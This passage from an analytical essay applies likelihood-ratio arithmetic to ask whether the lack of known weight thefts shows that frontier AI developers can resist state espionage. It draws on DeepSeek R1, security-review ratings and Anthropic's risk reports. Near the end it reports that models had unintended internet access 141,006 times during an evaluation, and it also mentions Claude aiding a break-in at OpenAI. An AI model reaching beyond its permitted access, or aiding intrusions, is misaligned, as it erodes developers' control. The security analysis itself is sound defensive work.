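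An observer who sees only the finished model can't easily separate these causes. An engineer who changes companies may bring the same training method that a spy could have stolen, and the improvement would look the same on a test. Someone who suspects espionage can therefore read almost any Chinese success as proof. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (July 2026) covered accusations of intellectual property theft while Chinese models were catching up, but several explanations that don't involve stolen weights could also explain those gains.

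Both a rival's sudden progress and the lack of it can be weak evidence about theft, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a Chinese company has a 20% chance of making a surprising jump if its government has stolen weights and a 10% chance if it hasn't. A jump then doubles the odds of theft, which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 18%. No jump multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which would lower the estimate only to about 9%. The lack of a jump changes the estimate so little because most thefts in this example don't produce one.

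A slowdown would not be conclusive either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes how Chinese models could trail by up to nine months because of chip controls and action against distillation. A Chinese intelligence service could have a stolen model throughout such a slowdown without sharing it with the companies falling behind.

### DeepSeek in 2025

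When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people suspected it of evading American limits on chip exports, distilling American models, and stealing technology outright. The suspicion that it had stolen weights came largely from surprise at how good the model was.

R1 looks less surprising on Epoch AI's index, where it scores 139.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 136.6, and o1, from December, scores 142.7. DeepSeek had come very close to the frontier without passing it.

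Timing also contributed to R1's success. OpenAI's o1 models were the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The approach brought large gains at once, with o1 scoring 13 points higher than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Once other developers knew this improvement was possible, they could look for ways to match it. Interconnects attributes R1's success to how quickly DeepSeek adopted the approach, ahead of many American companies.

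Researchers at the University of Virginia examined the other suspicions and found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the chip limits. They couldn't confirm the company's claim that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were designed to comply with the limits, but they calculated that its training methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on that hardware. They thought it likely that DeepSeek had distilled a strong model, such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the alternative required expensive work by human annotators.

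The researchers judged the theft of weights unlikely because there were no "secondary indicators" of it, but they did not specify what those indicators would be. For smuggled chips, they suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing. Investigators might similarly check for stolen weights by looking at whether a company had spent enough on chips and staff to train its model, or whether the model made the same unusual mistakes as an American one.

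The lack of signs of theft is good evidence against one kind, in which DeepSeek took an American model and released a lightly altered version as R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so an American developer could have compared them with its own, and there was a believable account of how DeepSeek had trained R1.

The secondary indicators are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek, or the Chinese government, had no stolen weights at all. If DeepSeek had used a stolen model only as a teacher, R1 would have shown signs of distillation, which the researchers thought likely anyway. The power and staff needed to train R1 would also have looked normal, because DeepSeek would still have trained it. Ordinary distillation through customer accounts remains the better explanation, since it was cheap and American agencies later accused DeepSeek of it in an advisory. But the secondary indicators can't be used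 to determine whether the teacher was a stolen model or one that DeepSeek queried through customer accounts. And if an intelligence service had stolen weights and kept them to itself, R1 would have shown no sign of the theft.

### A near copy would probably be caught

A rival's products are most likely to reveal a theft when the thief sells or publishes something close to the original. The developer could ask the suspect model for a planted phrase, try hundreds of fingerprinting prompts and, if the weights were public, compare the files. Any one test might fail, but the thief would have to defeat all of them without knowing which ones the developer had prepared. The Pangu accusation emerged within days, and Mistral's chief executive quickly acknowledged that the leaked Miqu model was his company's.

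The developer would also have more reason than usual to disclose a theft, because a copy on sale would take its customers and rumors about the similarity might already be spreading. Amir, Levi and Livne's study of share prices suggests that companies are more willing to disclose an attack when investors already suspect one.

We can therefore be fairly confident that no major Chinese company has been openly selling a near copy of an American frontier model for long. But a state that wants to keep its access to the developer or avoid sanctions has good reason not to allow such sales, so most successful thefts would probably leave no near copy for outsiders to examine.

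Before counting this route, the estimate of u, the chance that a theft has come to light without the victim's help, was 2% to 10%. If 2% to 10% of thefts have by now led to the public release of a near copy, and 50% to 80% of those copies have led to public exposure, that adds 1 to 8 percentage points. If another 20% to 40% of thefts have led to the release of a model that only learned from the stolen one, and people have traced 1% to 5% of these back to a theft, that adds 0.2 to 2 points. Together, the two cases add roughly 1 to 10 points to u.

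Since the developer would usually recognise its own model, some of these cases could equally count towards d and p. Including them all in u is simpler, as long as d doesn't count them again. If this route and the earlier ones are independent, the low figures give u = 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%, and the high figures give 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%. For thefts in the past year, u is probably in the lower half of that range, because a thief would have had little time to turn the weights into a product.

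## How much the clean record should change confidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier developers can resist a determined state operation, then learns that no theft of their weights has become public. The likelihood ratio shows roughly how much that should change their estimate. Nobody has measured any of the inputs, so the numbers below are illustrative.

In a middle case, there is a 60% chance that a capable state has mounted such an operation (a = 0.6). It succeeds 70% of the time against weak defenses (s_W = 0.7) and 5% of the time against resistant ones (s_R = 0.05). Victims have noticed half of all completed thefts (d = 0.5), 40% of those have become public from the victim's side (p = 0.4), and other routes have exposed 12.5% of thefts (u = 0.125). Visibility is then:

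k = 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.4)(1 − 0.125) = 0.3

The likelihood ratio is:

(1 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.991 / 0.874 = 1.13

A confidence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.13 gives 0.28, which is a confidence of 22%. The table compares this result with cases that assume fewer attempts, thefts that are more likely to become public, or both near-certain attempts and thefts that are very likely to become public.

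| Case | a | k | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts likely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 21% | 52% |
| Middle case | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.13 | 22% | 53% |
| Thefts highly visible | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.56 | 28% | 61% |
| Attempts near certain, thefts highly visible | 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.38 | 37% | 70% |

Even in the bottom row, someone who started out doubtful should stay doubtful.

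Some of the middle case's inputs are too high. Its detection rate of 0.5 is above the plausible range for weakly defended developers (0.2 to 0.45), which are the most likely to lose their weights, so 0.35 is a better value for d. OpenAI and Anthropic were private for most of the period and could legally stay quiet about a theft, which makes 0.3 more realistic for p. Thefts from the past year have had little time to surface by other routes, so u should be nearer 0.1.

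On the other hand, the success rate against weak defenses may be too low. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes break-ins, suspected to be by hackers tied to China, at several US government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. A developer may guard its weights more closely than those agencies guarded these networks, but a company with weak defenses probably wouldn't do much better. I think 0.8 is a fair value for s_W.

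The chance of an attempt can stay at 0.6. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on state espionage, thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). That is a reason to expect some espionage, but a spy can learn a lot from a developer without trying to steal its weights.

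With these changes, k falls to 0.19 and the likelihood ratio to 1.10. Someone who started at 20% still ends up at about 22%.

### Which input matters most

The quantities a, s_W and k appear in the denominator only as a product, so raising any one of them by half lowers the probability that weak defenses would produce a clean record by the same amount. The most important of the three is therefore the one with the largest proportional uncertainty. The next table starts from the adjusted case and varies one input at a time across its plausible range.

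| Input | Range | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility, k (moving d, p and u together) | 0.06 to 0.37 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Chance of an attempt, a | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Exposure by other routes, u | 0.03 to 0.19 | 1.06 to 1.14 |
| Disclosure or leak by the victim, p | 0.15 to 0.5 | 1.07 to 1.13 |
| Success against weak defenses, s_W | 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.07 to 1.12 |
| Detection by the victim, d | 0.2 to 0.45 | 1.07 to 1.11 |
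| Success against resistant defenses, s_R | 0.3 to 0 | 1.06 to 1.10 |

Visibility matters most, because its highest plausible value is about six times its lowest. The chance of an attempt comes next, with a threefold range. If every input is set to the end of its range that favors resistance, the likelihood ratio is 1.47, which would raise confidence from 20% to 27%. If they are all set to the other end, the ratio is 1.01.

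The clean record affects someone's final confidence that developers can resist states less than their starting confidence does. With the adjusted inputs, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 11%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at about 52%. They would still disagree about the labs about as much as before, even if they agreed completely about the record.

### One record for several companies

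Suppose five developers with no known thefts each have a 20% chance of having faced a determined operation, and k is rounded to 0.2. The likelihood ratio for each developer is then 0.998 / 0.968, or 1.03. If the five cases were independent, we could count each as separate evidence and multiply the ratios to get 1.16.

Attacks on different companies are unlikely to be independent. A government that decides frontier models are worth a major operation will probably consider all the leading companies as targets. If there is a 20% chance that a state attacks all five and an 80% chance that it attacks none, the probability of a clean record with weak defenses is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.84^5), or 0.88, where 0.84 is the chance that an attacked company has no publicly known theft. With resistant defenses the probability is 0.99, so the ratio between the two drops to 1.12.

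The defenses are also related, because developers buy the same security products, hire from the same small group of specialists and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules.) This holds even if the accusation in the title is wrong. If two developers keep weights with the same cloud company, one break-in there could expose both.

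In the extreme case, a single flaw would let a state into all five companies, and the same secrecy would hide all five thefts. Five clean records would then be no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio would return to 1.03. The true ratio is presumably between 1.03 and 1.16.

The 60% in the adjusted case is the chance that a state has attacked at least one developer. The chance that a state has attacked a particular company is lower. If that chance is 20%, the clean record would raise confidence in the company's defenses from 20% to about 20.5%.

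Correlation would also make a publicly known theft worse news. If a state stole one developer's weights through a flaw in software that other developers use, those developers' customers would have good reason to worry.

### Old silence and new models

The record covers several years, during which the models, the defenses and the attackers have all changed. Suppose there was a 30% chance of a determined operation before December 2025 and a 40% chance in the year since. The combined chance is 58%, close to the 60% in the adjusted case. Earlier thefts have had longer to surface, so let k be 0.3 for them and 0.1 for thefts from the past year. The likelihood ratio is then 1.07 for the earlier years and 1.03 for the past year.

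Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the years that are least relevant now. For a developer that rebuilt its security in early 2026, only the absence of known thefts in the past year can count as evidence that the new defenses work, and it is almost no evidence yet.

The older years of the clean record should count for less, because attackers are better equipped now and states have stronger reasons to attack than they did in 2023. The hackers suspected of breaching the US agencies had an AI-powered tool called Artex, which, according to AsiaOne, can automate attacks and help its users go after several organisations. The three researchers who broke into OpenAI in September had help from Claude. There is still some case for counting the older years, since a company whose defenses have only improved can still keep out attackers who are no better equipped than those it could keep out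 in 2024.

### Criminals are easier to rule out

A gang that steals a model has to make money from it, and most ways of doing that attract attention. It can sell copies, sell access to the model, or threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays. Someone who steals weights to impress other hackers will publish them straight away, so the theft will become known as quickly as the LLaMA and Miqu leaks did.

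In the adjusted case, suppose that criminals' own behavior exposes 80% of their thefts (u = 0.8). There are many gangs, so suppose also a 90% chance that at least one has made a serious attempt. Visibility rises to 0.82 and the likelihood ratio to 2.36. The public record seems to be as clean for criminals as it is for states. If it is, someone who was 50% confident that developers can stop criminals should become 70% confident.

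Some criminals would keep their thefts secret. A gang might accept a secret ransom payment or sell its only copy to an intelligence service. Even if criminals' behavior exposed only 40% of their thefts, the ratio would be 1.47, still well above the figure for states.

The lab official in Gladstone's story seems to have expected a spy to sell a stolen model, as a criminal would. The lack of stolen models on the market suggests that no one who wanted to sell a model has managed to steal one, but a spy may not want to sell.

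### The security reviews of December 2026

Security reviews are more direct evidence of a company's defenses than the absence of known thefts. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, well short of SL5, the level needed to resist a determined state operation.

The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. One critic, Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the story, gives the same rating and quotation. Reuters could not verify the report. An earlier essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had already described frontier companies as roughly at SL3, so the ratings surprised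 few people in the field. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the people making these estimates may rely on the same public information.

According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards, so the claim that RAND also carried out the assessments comes from Anthropic's reply.

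The objection is fair. Reviewers who can't see a company's network may miss controls that it keeps secret, and they can't test whether the controls they know about work. Their rating could be too low, or too high if they took the company's published list at face value. But it is much easier to mistake SL3 for something slightly better or worse than to overlook SL5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow their research. A company that had done this thoroughly would work quite differently, and its staff, suppliers and cloud providers would know.

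Anthropic, which does have access to its own systems, has said much the same about states. It protects its more capable models under its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic described the standard's security measures as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors". An earlier version of its policy, quoted on LessWrong in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, lists the attackers it aimed to stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. The list includes state programs only if they use broad techniques and don't single out a target.

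In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put three kinds of attacker outside the standard:

- state programs that specifically target the company, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- sophisticated insiders, including anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights

The state programs on that list fit the description of a determined state operation almost exactly. The August report repeats that the most skilled state attackers are out of scope. According to ai.rud.is's summary, it also says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

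A careful company might declare an attacker out of scope even if it could stop that attacker, because it may prefer to promise less than it can deliver. Anthropic has a reason to be careful, since critics have accused it of failing to meet its commitments. But the February report also states that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A company that sells to governments and large businesses gains little by exaggerating its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than a rival's criticism would be. Anthropic's remark about other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if they can't stop such attackers either.

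OpenAI's rating depends more on the outside reviews. The break-in by Hacktron's three researchers supports a low estimate, but they didn't take any weights, and getting into a company is easier than getting its most protected files out.

The same arithmetic applies to a security review. Suppose a review would rate a weakly defended developer at SL3 or lower 90% of the time, and would wrongly rate a resistant developer that low 10% of the time. A low rating then divides the odds of resistance by nine, reducing the probability from 20% to 2.7%. Adding the clean record raises it to 3.0%.

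Someone who accepts Anthropic's objection might think the reviewers would misjudge a resistant developer 30% of the time. The low rating would then divide the odds by three, lowering a 20% probability to 7.7%, or to 8.4% with the clean record included. Offsetting even this unreliable review would take about 12 independent clean records of the same strength.

### What a forecast of theft measures

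Forecasts don't offer a good way around these guesses. The forecasting site Metaculus asks whether anyone will steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030, which is slightly different from asking whether developers can resist states. Only six people had made forecasts by the end of 2024, too few to rely on. The site displayed figures of 65% and 57% beside the question, but these look like settings on the form for entering a prediction, so neither is clearly the group's forecast.

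The question also covers more than state theft. A leak or theft by a careless employee, a criminal or a customer with early access could settle it, as the LLaMA and Miqu leaks suggest. Even a well-supported answer is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a state will succeed.

In practice, a forecasting question about whether a state will steal model weights can resolve as "yes" only if somebody finds out. Forecasters who understand that are estimating the chance of a theft that becomes public, which is the product of a (the chance that a state tries), s (the chance that the attempt succeeds) and k (the chance that the public learns of a successful theft within five years). If they gave a 10% chance of a publicly known state theft, the implied chance of a theft would be 33% if k were 0.3, and 67% if k were 0.15. A low forecast could therefore mean that developers are secure, or merely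 that nobody expects to hear about a theft. Forecasters could help more by estimating a, s and k separately.

### Making a clean record worth more

Several changes would make future thefts more visible. The table starts from the adjusted case and leaves u at 0.1. The improved values are guesses at what each change might achieve.

| Change | d | p | k | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
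| Logs kept for years | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| Regular test thefts, with repairs afterwards | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| Logs and test thefts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.17 |
| Mandatory reports with published counts | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.53 |

Old logs let a company check for problems it did not know to look for at the time. According to thezvi, Anthropic checked its records in July and found that its models had had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during a security evaluation.

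In another case, a setting turned off Anthropic's biology filters on contractors' traffic for nearly a year and also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged. According to ai.rud.is, the company had kept transcripts, searched them afterwards, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But a developer that deletes its network logs after 90 days could not search them for signs of a spy who left six months ago.

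A company could run a test theft by hiring a team to try to copy out a dummy file as large as a real model, without warning the security staff. It would record whether anyone noticed, either during the transfer or in the following months. Detection during the transfer would be evidence about s, because the theft would have failed, while later detection would be evidence about d.

Even 20 tests would be useful. If staff noticed all 20 completed thefts, we could be fairly sure that their detection rate against the test team was at least 86%, since a lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The rate against a foreign intelligence service would probably be lower. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which could make the test teams more realistic. Outsiders would learn from the tests only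 if the company published the results.

Better detection alone can't achieve much. If developers noticed every theft but disclosed or leaked only 30% of them, k would still reach only 0.37.

Mandatory reporting has a larger effect in the table, provided that the public sees the totals. A regulator could publish the number of weight thefts reported each quarter without naming the victims or describing the methods. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 already includes a duty to report any theft of a covered model's weights, but not a published count. A count of zero would be more informative than silence, because every developer would have had to say whether its weights had been stolen and could face penalties for lying. The count would have to include thefts that the government has classified, or it might omit the most serious thefts by states.

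With all three changes in place, a clean record would raise confidence that developers can resist states from 20% to 28%. The likelihood ratio would be 1.53, limited mainly by the possibility that no state has tried to steal the weights. Even if every theft became public, the ratio would rise only to 1.87, assuming a 60% chance of an attempt.

Counting failed attempts would avoid that limit. In the adjusted case, a resistant developer defeats a determined operation 95% of the time, and a weak one does so 20% of the time. One confirmed defeat of such an operation would therefore multiply the odds that the developer is resistant by 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75, raising the probability from 20% to 54%. That increase is far larger than years without a publicly known theft can produce, and it doesn't depend on how likely an attempt was.

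Companies would be keen to announce that they had stopped a state from stealing their weights, so someone independent would need to check such claims. The investigators would have to establish that a state was behind the attempt, that its effort to reach the weights went well beyond the routine probing every large company faces, and that it hadn't got them by another route.
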